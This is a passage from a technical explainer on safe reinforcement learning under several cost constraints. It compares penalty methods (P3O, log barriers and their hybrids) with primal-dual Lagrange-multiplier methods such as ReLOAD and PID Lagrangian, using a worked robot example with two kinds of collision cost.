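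Replacing a limit on the benchmark's aggregate cost with separate limits did not always reduce the reward. On the task with vases, an agent with a limit of 15 on each of the three costs earned a return of 14.15, with an aggregate cost of 12.45. An agent that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained with a limit on the aggregate alone earned 12.5, with an aggregate cost of 17.2. On the box-pushing task, the returns were similar (5.16 with separate limits and 5.3 with the aggregate limit), but the aggregate cost was 9.42 with separate limits, compared with 12.4. The agents with separate limits also had a prediction network for each cost, which may account for part of the improvement.

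## Can a penalty for each cost keep all of them under their limits?

Subtracting a fixed amount for every pillar hit penalises the robot even when it is well within its pillar limit. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), the method from the Navigation experiment, instead gives each cost its own penalty, which is zero up to the limit and then grows in proportion to the excess. A single penalty factor, κ, multiplies all the penalties. With κ at 20, Zhang and colleagues kept both kinds of hit within their limits in Navigation. Whether P3O works on other tasks depends largely on κ.

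### The P3O loss

P3O minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_R(\theta)+\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{0,\;\mathcal{L}_{C_i}(\theta)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is PPO's clipped reward objective with its sign reversed. The term for cost $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{C_i}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(rA_{C_i},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_{C_i}\big)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big),$$

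where $\pi_k$ is the policy that collected the data. The last part is the current excess over the limit, and the expectation predicts how the update will change it. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts the excess from a total over the episode to the per-step scale of the advantages.

Suppose the robot has a pillar cost return of 35 against a limit of 20, and γ is 0.99. The excess part is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. Before the update, every ratio $r$ is 1 and the average advantage is zero, so the penalty is 0.15κ. The penalty becomes zero once the expectation has fallen to −0.15.

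PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms for the reward, whereas P3O takes the maximum for a cost, so both estimates are pessimistic. If an action has a cost advantage of 1 and the update halves its probability, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. P3O uses 0.8, which includes only part of the decrease. If the update raises the probability by half, the terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and P3O uses 1.5, which includes the whole increase.

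The gradient of the loss weights each cost's gradient by κ while that cost's penalty term is positive, and by 0 otherwise.

### One round of training

The agent collects data and estimates the advantages, using one prediction network for the reward and one for each cost. It then takes a series of gradient steps on the loss with the same data. After each step it computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the experiments, it stopped once the average divergence passed 0.01, then updated the prediction networks and collected new data.

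Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ and report that both worked. The first is to multiply κ by a constant greater than 1 after every gradient step, up to a maximum. The second is to keep κ fixed and normalise the advantages to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so that the same κ can be used for tasks with very different rewards.

If normalising rescales the cost advantages but not the excess, the sum of the two no longer reaches zero when the predicted cost meets the limit. With a standard deviation of 2, for instance, the normalised advantages give only half the predicted fall in cost, so the penalty stays on for longer than it should. The next round measures the cost again, which limits the error.

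### Why a finite κ can be enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Such a penalty is called exact. For a single cost, the intuition is that one more pillar hit at the limit gains the agent a reward equal to the pillar multiplier but adds a penalty of κ, so if κ is larger, the agent loses more than it gains by exceeding the limit.

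For several costs, let $\bar\theta$ be the solution of the constrained problem and $\lambda_i$ its multipliers. Write $\ell$ for the reward term of the loss, $x_i$ for the term of cost $i$, and $[x]^+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Then for any parameters θ,

$$\begin{aligned}\ell(\theta)+\sum_i\kappa\,[x_i(\theta)]^+&\ge \ell(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,[x_i(\theta)]^+\\&\ge \ell(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,x_i(\theta)\\&\ge \ell(\bar\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,x_i(\bar\theta)=\ell(\bar\theta).\end{aligned}$$

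The top line holds because κ is at least as large as every multiplier, and the next line holds because $[x]^+$ is never smaller than $x$. The bottom inequality assumes that $\bar\theta$ minimises the Lagrangian, and the equality after it follows from complementary slackness. Since $\bar\theta$ satisfies every limit, its penalty is zero, so no other parameters have a lower penalised loss.

The theorem also claims the converse, that every minimiser of the penalised loss solves the constrained problem, but this is guaranteed only if κ is strictly larger than every multiplier. If κ equals the largest multiplier, a policy that breaks a limit still can't do better than $\bar\theta$, but the inequalities allow it to tie. This happens in the four-route example when κ is 11/135, or about 0.0815. Taking B 62.5% of the time and C 37.5% then scores the same after penalties as the joint optimum, although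 it averages 33 pillar hits against a limit of 20.

### Where the proof can fail

The assumption that $\bar\theta$ minimises the Lagrangian is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues infer it from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. But these require only that the Lagrangian's gradient be zero at $\bar\theta$. In a convex problem, a zero gradient guarantees a minimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so a zero gradient can also occur at a saddle point or a maximum.

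Suppose a robot has one parameter, its speed $v$, which can be anything from 0 to 3. Its reward is $v^2$ and its cost is $v$, with a limit of 1. The best permitted speed is 1, for a reward of 1. Raising the limit to 1.01 would add about 0.02 to the reward, so the multiplier is 2. Yet with κ at 2, a speed of 3 gives a reward of 9 and a penalty of 4, which leaves 5, so the robot does better by breaking the limit. Staying at a speed of 1 is better only if κ exceeds 4.

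When κ is between 2 and 4, the result of gradient training depends on the robot's starting speed. With κ at 2.5, training that starts at a speed of 0.5 raises the speed to 1 and keeps it there, because just above the limit the penalty grows faster than the reward. Training that starts at a speed of 2 raises it to 3.

Randomising removes the difficulty. If the robot can choose its speed at random before each run, its best policy is to drive at 3 in a third of runs and stand still in the rest. The average cost is then 1 and the average reward is 3. The multiplier is now 3, and any κ above 3 is enough. The same holds for CMDPs generally, because over all randomised policies the problem is a linear program in the occupation measures, and the solution of a linear program minimises its Lagrangian. However, a neural network can represent only some of those policies. For example, one that outputs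 an average speed plus a little noise can't randomly pick either 0 or 3.

So the theorem is only a guide for a real agent, although it holds for an idealised one. With a real agent, a κ slightly above the multipliers may be too small even if the designer knows their values.

### One κ for two costs

Even where the theorem applies, κ must exceed the largest multiplier, which may belong to a cost the designer isn't worried about. In the four-route example, the joint multipliers are 0.067 for hazards and 0.081 for pillars. Because the policy consists of four probabilities and every return is a weighted average, the penalised problem can be solved exactly for any κ.

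| Shared κ | Best policy | Reward | Hazard cost (limit 25) | Pillar cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A always | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.05 to 0.070 | 30% A, 70% B | 8.6 | 25 | 47 |
| 0.070 to 0.081 | 62.5% B, 37.5% C | 7.63 | 25 | 33.1 |
| Above 0.081 | 33% B, 41% C, 26% D | 6.56 | 25 | 20 |

With κ at 0.04, the agent always takes A, even though a hazard penalty of 0.04 was just enough when only the hazard limit was in force. Moving a run from A to B avoids 50 hazard hits but adds 10 pillar hits, and κ now penalises both. The move therefore cuts the penalised total by 40 hits and loses 2 in reward, so κ has to reach 0.05 to offset that loss.

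With κ at 0.07 (just inside the second row of the table), the agent meets the hazard limit but still averages 47 pillar hits. Its reward is 8.6, and the penalty for its 27 excess pillar hits is 0.07 × 27 = 1.89, which leaves 6.71. The policy that keeps both limits has no penalty, but its reward is only 6.56. Raising κ to 0.09 increases the first policy's penalty to 2.43 and leaves it with 6.17, so the policy that keeps both limits now scores higher.

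Raising κ from 0.04 to 0.07 also increases the pillar cost from 40 to 47. Each excess pillar hit now carries a larger penalty, but the stronger hazard penalty pushes the agent onto route B. A designer who watched only the hazard cost would conclude that κ was large enough, and at 0.07 it does exceed the hazard multiplier.

The κ needed also depends on the units of each cost. If the software recorded pillar hits in tens, with a limit of 2, the pillar multiplier would be 0.81. A κ of 0.09 would then be far too small, and the agent would go back to 47 pillar hits. Dividing each cost by its limit first would help in this example, because it makes the multipliers nearly equal (1.67 for hazards and 1.63 for pillars). But they are close only by coincidence, and a cost with a generous limit can still have a very different multiplier from one with a strict limit. The designer could also choose a separate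 factor for each cost, say 0.07 for hazards and 0.09 for pillars, but would then have to guess two weights again.

Zhang and colleagues reject a squared penalty because it gives the exact solution only as κ goes to infinity. But it seems to have an advantage with the four routes, because its weight grows with the breach, so a single κ can produce a different weight for each cost. With κ at 0.07, the best policy under squared penalties has 25.5 hazard hits and 20.6 pillar hits. It slightly exceeds both limits, which is arguably better than meeting one and exceeding the other by 27.

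### Why κ can't simply be huge

If κ only had to be large enough, a designer could set it to a million. The trouble is that the loss is an approximation. The exact penalised problem averages the advantages over the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent has data only from states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues show that this substitution causes an error of at most order $\kappa m\sqrt{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of costs and δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. Their proof gives the bound as

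$$(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

in which ε is the largest average advantage, over all states and over the reward and the costs.

With two costs and the settings from the experiments (κ = 20, γ = 0.99 and a divergence δ of 0.01), the bound is about 574ε. That is too loose to guarantee anything useful about a real update, so the bound is useful only for showing how it scales with κ, δ and the number of costs. Doubling κ roughly doubles the bound, and to offset that the agent would have to cut δ to a quarter, which means smaller and slower policy changes. Each additional cost also raises the bound.

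The exactness theorem requires κ to be above a set of unknown multipliers, but κ also needs to be small to keep the error bound low. A large κ also makes training less smooth near a limit, because a cost's weight jumps between 0 and κ as its predicted value crosses the limit. If κ is ten times the multiplier, the penalty has to be active about a tenth of the time to balance the reward.

Experimental findings differ on how much trouble this causes. Zhang and colleagues found stable results over a wide range of κ. With a single cost, their four-legged robot had an average cost of 46.2, under the limit of 50. Its average return was 253.9, compared with 189.8 for PPO with a learned Lagrange multiplier. On an apple-gathering task, the average cost was 0.51, negligibly over the limit of 0.5.

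P3O did much worse in a later test. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on eight single-cost tasks with a limit of 25. On a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals, P3O earned a return of 0.82, against 19.98 for CPO, and still exceeded the limit with an average cost of 27.9. On a humanoid running task, its cost was 285.8. Sun and colleagues blame the difficulty of choosing the penalty, since one that is too small lets the agent break the limit and one that is too large makes it too cautious to explore near the limit, where the high rewards often are.

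These numbers call for caution because they come from the developers of a competing method, who trained each agent with one fixed random seed and varied only the evaluation seeds. The results table also lists identical figures for CPO and P3O on one of the car tasks, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. Still, a cost more than eleven times the limit is hard to explain as noise, and it is consistent with a κ that suits some tasks and not others.

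### A barrier below the limit

A penalty can also begin before the agent reaches the limit. The log barrier in Interior-point Policy Optimization, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on bombs and mines, does this. The agent maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\big),$$

where $L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is PPO's clipped objective and $t$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The bracket is the slack, the distance between a cost return and its limit.

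The derivative of the barrier gives cost $i$ a weight of $1/(t\times\text{slack}_i)$, which acts as a multiplier and, unlike κ, adjusts to each cost. If the pillar cost needs a larger weight than the hazard cost, the agent ends up a little closer to the pillar limit. In the four-route example with $t=10$, the best policy has 23.5 hazard hits and 18.8 pillar hits and earns 6.36, 0.2 less than the joint optimum. With $t=100$, the costs are 24.85 and 19.88 and the reward is 6.54. There is no range of $t$ in which the agent meets one limit and ignores the other.

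Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier's solution falls short of the constrained optimum by at most $m/t$, provided the solution is strictly inside every limit. The proof uses the barrier's weights as multipliers. Each weight times its slack is $1/t$, so the $m$ costs contribute $m/t$ to the gap. For two costs, the bound is 0.2 at $t=10$ and 0.02 at $t=100$, which matches the losses in the example. However, the proof also treats a point with zero gradient as a minimum of the Lagrangian, so the bound has the same weakness as P3O's theorem when the policy is a neural network.

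Choosing $t$ is easier than choosing κ in one respect. Liu and colleagues found that both reward and cost rise with $t$, so a designer can search for a good value by repeated halving. They usually started from the largest discounted return and needed only a few rounds. However, a larger $t$ slows convergence.

The barrier's main drawback is that the initial policy must already be under every limit. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the objective has no value for a policy that exceeds any of them. The Navigation agent broke its hazard limit from the start, so it could not have used a plain log barrier. Liu and colleagues' apple task seems to have had this problem too, since their untrained agent collected about eight times as many bombs as the usual limit allowed. They write that the agent must first change its policy to satisfy the constraint, but their published algorithm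 has no separate step for this. P3O works from any starting policy, which Zhang and colleagues present as one of its main advantages over the barrier.

Sampling noise also causes difficulty because the agent estimates its cost returns from a batch of episodes. With $t=20$, a slack of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5, and a slack of 0.01 gives a weight of 5. A small error in the estimated cost can therefore change the weight tenfold or push the estimate over the limit, where the barrier is undefined.

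### Penalties that combine the two ideas

Recent methods try to keep the barrier's advantage, a penalty that rises before a cost reaches its limit, without requiring a starting policy that already meets the limits. Three of them define their losses for any number of costs, but each task in the benchmark results has only one cost and one limit. Those results can't show whether one penalty setting is enough for two costs with different multipliers.

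Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the corner in P3O's penalty. Above the limit, the penalty in their Incrementally Penalized PPO is still proportional to the excess. Below it, the agent receives a small bonus that grows with the slack and levels off at α, a number the designer chooses. If $x$ is the predicted excess, the penalty is η times

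$$\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

η plays the part of κ. At a slack of $s$, the cost has a weight of $\eta e^{-s/\alpha}$, so the weight fades as the agent moves away from the limit instead of dropping to zero at once. A robot with a slack of 10 pillar hits and an α of 0.5 would hardly notice the bonus.

A binding cost settles where its weight equals its multiplier λ, which leaves it $\alpha\ln(\eta/\lambda)$ under its limit. If η is ten times λ and α is 0.5, the agent stays about 1.15 hits under the limit and gives up a little reward. This seems to contradict their theorem that training converges to a solution of the constrained problem if η is at least the largest multiplier, although a second theorem does allow for an extra error from the shape of the penalty. The exactness claim also relies on Slater's condition, which requires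 that some policy be strictly under every limit. This condition guarantees strong duality for convex problems, but optimizing a neural network isn't a convex problem.

Starting the penalty slightly before a cost reaches its limit may help. In experiments with a two-legged running robot and a humanoid, Hazra and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 gave the best compliance, while 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations. As α approaches zero, the penalty becomes the same as P3O's, so this comparison is some evidence for starting early. But they used a different α for each of the three benchmark suites (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0), even though the limit was always 25. The method adds a setting to tune and still needs a large enough η.

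*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log barrier until a cost's slack shrinks to $1/\tau^2$, then replaces it with a straight line that has the barrier's slope at that point. That slope is τ, which corresponds to Liu and colleagues' $t$, so no cost can have a weight above τ. The straight line also gives the objective a value for every policy, so training can start with a policy that exceeds the limits.

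Once a cost exceeds its limit, this barrier is a linear penalty with a factor of τ, so τ must again exceed the largest multiplier. If the rewards in the four-route example were 100 times larger, the multipliers would rise to 6.7 and 8.1. With τ at 7, the pillar weight could never reach 8.1, and the agent would stay within the hazard limit but exceed the pillar limit, averaging about 47 pillar hits. With τ at 10, it would stay within both limits.

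Yang and colleagues also give the agent a bonus for exploring near a limit. The bonus depends on the absolute value of the cost advantage, so the formula rewards raising the cost as much as lowering it. The paper's 2025 preprint states that the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards a lower cost, but its formula doesn't include that condition either. With the bonus, the bound on the gap becomes $m/\tau$ plus the largest possible total bonus.

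The method did well with one cost. In their preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent and averaged the results over six random seeds. For the two-legged runner, which had a limit of 450, the method's average cost was 431.8 (95% confidence interval ±15.9). A Lagrangian version of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, averaged 515.3 (±294.2) and earned less reward. The method's narrow interval supports the claim that early pressure reduces swings around the limit.

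Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization, the method that Sun and colleagues compared with P3O, uses the same linear penalty as P3O but doesn't apply the full factor at once. It gives each cost a slack variable, which may become negative at a price of σ per unit, and solves the resulting problem in alternating steps. The algorithm improves the policy, then adjusts the slack variables, then updates a multiplier for each cost. For cost $i$, the last two steps together amount to

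$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\min\{\sigma,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_i+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{C_i}\}\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{C_i}$ is the predicted excess and ρ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over its limit, falls while it is under, and stops at σ. Two costs can therefore end up with different weights, such as 0.067 and 0.081, even though they share the same σ. A generous σ does less harm than a generous κ because it is only a ceiling.

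The results fit this account. Sun and colleagues varied σ from 5 to 40 on all eight tasks, and the returns barely changed. On six tasks, the average cost stayed below 25 at every setting but one, where it was 25.8. On the two goal tasks, it was between 27 and 34 at every setting. If a low ceiling had caused those breaches, raising it eightfold should have clearly reduced them, but it didn't. Sun and colleagues point instead to the goal tasks' sparse rewards and changing obstacle layouts, which made them hard for every method.

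## How do primal-dual methods find a separate weight for each cost?

A primal-dual method gives each cost its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weights can start at zero, and the method corrects them during training as it measures the costs. Hazard hits and pillar hits can therefore end up with different weights without the designer having to guess them before training, as a fixed penalty factor would require.

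### The update

Each round has two steps. The agent improves its policy on the reward minus the weighted costs, and the algorithm then adjusts every multiplier:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}&\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[J(\pi)-\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{k}\,J_{C_i}(\pi)\Big]\\ \lambda_i^{k+1}&=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i^{k}+\beta\,\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1})-d_i\big)\big\}\end{aligned}$$

Here β is the step size. If β is 0.001, a policy that exceeds the pillar limit by 20 hits raises the pillar multiplier by 0.02, and a policy that stays 15 hits under the limit lowers it by 0.015. The multiplier can't go below zero because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for hitting pillars.

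Training a neural network to completion in every round would be slow, so most algorithms make a modest policy update and then adjust the multipliers. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multipliers change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, with such slow multipliers, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

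The right step size β still depends on the units of each cost. If the software recorded pillar hits in tens, each excess would be a tenth as large and the multiplier would need to be ten times as large, so β would have to be 100 times as large for training to proceed at the same pace. Unlike a penalty factor that is too small, which leaves the cost permanently over its limit, a step size that is too small only delays the correction.

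### Eight rounds on the four routes

In the four-route example, the limits are 25 hazard hits and 20 pillar hits. Suppose both multipliers start at zero, β is 0.001, and the agent takes whichever route is worth most after penalties in every round. A negative excess means the cost is under its limit.

| Round | Hazard multiplier | Pillar multiplier | Best route | Hazard excess | Pillar excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
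| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.020 | A | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.040 | B | −15 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.070 | B | −15 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.100 | C | 25 | −15 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.085 | C | 25 | −15 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.070 | B | −15 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 0.100 | D | −20 | −15 |

Each of the first seven choices breaches at least one limit. Route A breaches both, so both multipliers rise until the agent switches to B in round 3. B has few hazards and many pillars, so the hazard multiplier falls while the pillar multiplier keeps rising. By round 5 this has made the agent switch to C, which has many hazards and few pillars. D becomes the best choice only in round 8, when both multipliers are high enough.

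The agent doesn't stay on D, because both costs are now under their limits and so both multipliers fall. In round 9, C is the best route again. In round 19, the agent goes back to A, with 60 hazard hits and 40 pillar hits. Stopping training after round 18 or round 20 would give D, which meets both limits, but stopping after round 19 would give A, the worst policy.

The multipliers are often close to optimal. In round 6 they are 0.065 and 0.085, near the optimal 0.067 and 0.081, but the agent still takes route C and has 50 hazard hits. The best policy under both limits picks randomly among routes B, C and D, and an agent that always takes the single best route can't follow that policy in any one round.

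### Why the average can keep limits that the latest policy breaks

The multipliers keep a running total of the excesses. Starting from zero, a multiplier that never reaches its floor equals β times the sum of all the excesses so far. The floor can only make it larger than that, so after $K$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_i^{K}}{\beta K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The average excess then can't stay above zero, because a persistent excess would make the multiplier grow without bound.

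In the example, neither multiplier can exceed 0.12. Only A and B raise the pillar multiplier, and the agent chooses neither when that multiplier is above 0.089, because C or D is then worth more. A single round adds at most 0.03 to it. The same reasoning keeps the hazard multiplier below 0.1. The average excess after $K$ rounds is therefore at most 120/K hits. The agent averages 31.9 hazard hits and 30.6 pillar hits over the first 8 rounds, and 28.25 and 23.75 over the first 20. After 1,000 rounds, neither average can be more than 0.12 above its limit.

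A designer can deploy this average by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random before each run. Each expected cost then equals its average over the rounds. If the policies are neural networks, the designer has to store many of them, including the unsafe early ones.

Averaging the networks' parameters instead would need only one network, but it doesn't produce the average behaviour. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed this in *ReLOAD* (2023) on a two-state task in which the limit allowed the agent to take the rewarded action at most half the time. When the policy was a table of probabilities, the latest policy oscillated but the average converged. With a neural network, neither the latest policy nor the one with averaged parameters converged.

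It is also a mistake to train a fresh agent with the final multipliers held fixed. In the four-route example, B, C and D are each worth 3.26 at the optimal multipliers, so always taking B, with its 50 pillar hits, scores as well as the right lottery. Moskovitz and colleagues call this mistake the scalarization fallacy. In their experiments on simulated robots, agents trained with fixed multipliers averaged from earlier runs did worse than agents trained with the researchers' own method.

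### Why the multipliers need joint tuning

The multipliers that suit each limit alone, 0.040 for hazards and 0.086 for pillars, fail when used together because they make route C the best choice. Route C has 50 hazard hits, which is 25 over the limit, and its pillar hits are 15 under their limit. One round of the joint update begins to correct this by raising the hazard multiplier to 0.065 and lowering the pillar multiplier to 0.071.

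A designer might try to fix the problem by tuning the multipliers in turn, holding one fixed while adjusting the other. With the hazard multiplier at 0.040, meeting the pillar limit requires a pillar multiplier of 0.0743, at which A and C tie and the right mixture of them has 20 pillar hits. With the pillar multiplier fixed at that value, meeting the hazard limit requires a hazard multiplier of 0.0586, at which B and C tie. Retuning the pillar multiplier then changes nothing, because 0.0743 is still the right value for the pillar limit alone.

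The procedure is now stuck at the wrong multipliers. A mixture of 62.5% B and 37.5% C has 25 hazard hits, and a mixture of one third B and two thirds C has 20 pillar hits, but no mixture of B and C meets both limits. The agent needs D to meet both, but D is worth only 3.34 at these multipliers, compared with 3.70 for B and C.

Updating both multipliers together gets past this point. One round on B and one on C produce a combined excess of 10 hazard hits and 15 pillar hits, so both multipliers rise. They keep rising, on average, until D is worth choosing. Updating either multiplier alone would not have changed it, since each was already right given the other.

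### Is there always a right set of multipliers?

Let $q(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach with multipliers $\lambda$. For a policy that meets every limit, the Lagrangian is at least the policy's reward return, so $q(\lambda)$ is never below the best feasible reward. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of $q(\lambda)$ and the best feasible reward. In the four-route example, the optimal multipliers give 3.26 + 0.067 × 25 + 0.081 × 20, or about 6.56. This equals the best reward under both limits, so the gap is zero.

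This result requires the lottery. If the agent had to commit to a single route, its best feasible reward would be 4, from D, but the smallest $q$ would still be 6.56. That would leave a gap of 2.56 that no pair of multipliers could close.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for any number of constraints if the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds (some policy stays strictly within every limit). Their proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of a third policy, whose reward and costs are the same weighted average of the first two policies' rewards and costs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and under Slater's condition this is enough to make the gap zero.

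The theorem covers all randomised policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from those of the policy it has to imitate. They also concede that common networks don't fit the assumption well, because these networks output only an average action and perhaps a variance. The robot from the fixed-penalty discussion, whose reward is the square of its speed, has this problem if its network can output only one speed. The best permitted fixed speed earns 1 but the smallest $q$ is 3, so the gap is 2.

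Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval. The gap is positive in this example, but it is zero when the interval shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants guarantees for a range of possible environments therefore can't rely on the theorem for ordinary CMDPs.

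### From good multipliers to a good policy

A zero gap means the right multipliers exist. Paternain and colleagues also bound the number of rounds an algorithm needs to find them. The algorithm starts the multipliers at zero and retrains the policy nearly to its optimum in each round. With a constant step size, the multipliers reach a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the step size, how well the policy is trained and the network.

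This bound applies to $q(\lambda)$, not to the costs of the latest policy. In round 6 of the four-route run, for example, $q$ is 6.65, within 0.1 of the optimum, but the agent's hazard cost is twice the limit.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, bound the reward and the cost directly. Their paper extends an analysis they published in 2020. Instead of jumping to the best action, the method multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its weighted advantage, so good actions become more likely by degrees. For a policy stored as a table, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, they prove after $T$ rounds that

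$$\text{average loss of reward}\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}},\qquad \text{average excess}\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}}.$$

ξ is the room to spare in Slater's condition. The bounds don't grow with the number of states or actions, which is unusual. They are still very loose for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and guaranteeing an average loss of at most 1 would take 4.9 billion rounds.

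Both bounds are averages over all rounds. Ding and colleagues average the excess before discarding negative values, so rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. An agent that alternated forever between 50 and 0 hazard hits would satisfy the bound for a limit of 25. Ding and colleagues prove the result for one constraint and remark that the guarantees extend readily to several.

### Making the latest policy converge

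The oscillation arises because training adjusts the policy to raise the Lagrangian and the multipliers to lower it. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which one player picks $x$ to minimise the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. But if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the point $(x, y)$ spirals outwards, and its squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step.

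ReLOAD, short for Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent, has both sides extrapolate. Each uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For a multiplier, the update becomes

$$\lambda_i^{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i^{k}+\beta\,\big(2J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-J_{C_i}(\pi_{k-1})-d_i\big)\big\}.$$

Suppose the pillar cost has a limit of 20, was 50 in the last round and is 30 now. The ordinary update raises the multiplier because the cost is still 10 over the limit. The optimistic update extrapolates the trend to a cost of 10, which is below the limit, so it already lowers the multiplier and overshoots less. The policy update has to extrapolate too, because Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some problems making only one of the two updates optimistic isn't enough. This is inconvenient because it requires changing the reinforcement learning algorithm and keeping a copy of the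 previous value network.

The ReLOAD paper proves that the latest policy and multipliers converge when the problem is written in terms of occupation measures, which makes it convex. For neural network policies, it has experiments but no such proof. In one experiment, a two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The ordinary primal-dual agent typically either walked upright, ignoring the limit, or lay on the ground. The ReLOAD agent learned a kneeling walk that kept it below the limit.

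In the same task, the ordinary agent's training looked stable when averaged over several random seeds, although individual runs swung sharply between the two behaviours. Oscillations that are out of step cancel out in the average, so an averaged curve close to the limit is weak evidence that any single trained policy is close to it.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also aims to make the latest policy converge, using policy gradient methods. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead treats the multipliers as part of the agent's state, so a single policy can respond to any weights, and the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts. In deployment, such an agent would keep cycling through the four routes, and the running average of each cost would approach its limit. This suits tasks where only the long-run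 average matters, but individual runs would still break the limits.

### Feedback control of the multipliers

Stooke and colleagues observe that the ordinary multiplier update is what control engineers call an integral controller, one that reacts only to the accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. Because the multiplier takes time to fall, it then pushes the cost far below the limit.

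Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term to the integral. For a cost with excess Δ, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\},$$

where $I$ is the accumulated excess, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The three factors $K$ are settings.

Suppose the pillar cost has a limit of 20 and falls from 40 to 30 to 20. With only the integral term and $K_I$ at 0.001, the multiplier is 0.02, then 0.03, then 0.03 again. Adding a proportional term with $K_P$ at 0.002 gives 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03, so the multiplier now shrinks as the cost approaches its limit. The derivative term can act even earlier, since it penalises a cost that is rising quickly while still under the limit.

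With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. A larger $K_I$ removed the oscillations but reduced the return, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of $K_I$.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after a lot of tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, both methods earned a task reward of 2.91, but PID had a lower mean cost (13.72 against 16.65) and a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). All these comparisons come from developers of rival methods, who may have tuned PID less carefully than their own algorithms. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation,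 though, because PID was originally claimed to be easy to tune.

### A quadratic term in the Lagrangian

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the policy's loss as well as the multiplier update. Let $x_i$ be the predicted excess of cost $i$. Their method, APPO, adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian, with the effect that the gradient of cost $i$ has the weight

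$$\max\{0,\ \lambda_i+\sigma x_i\},$$

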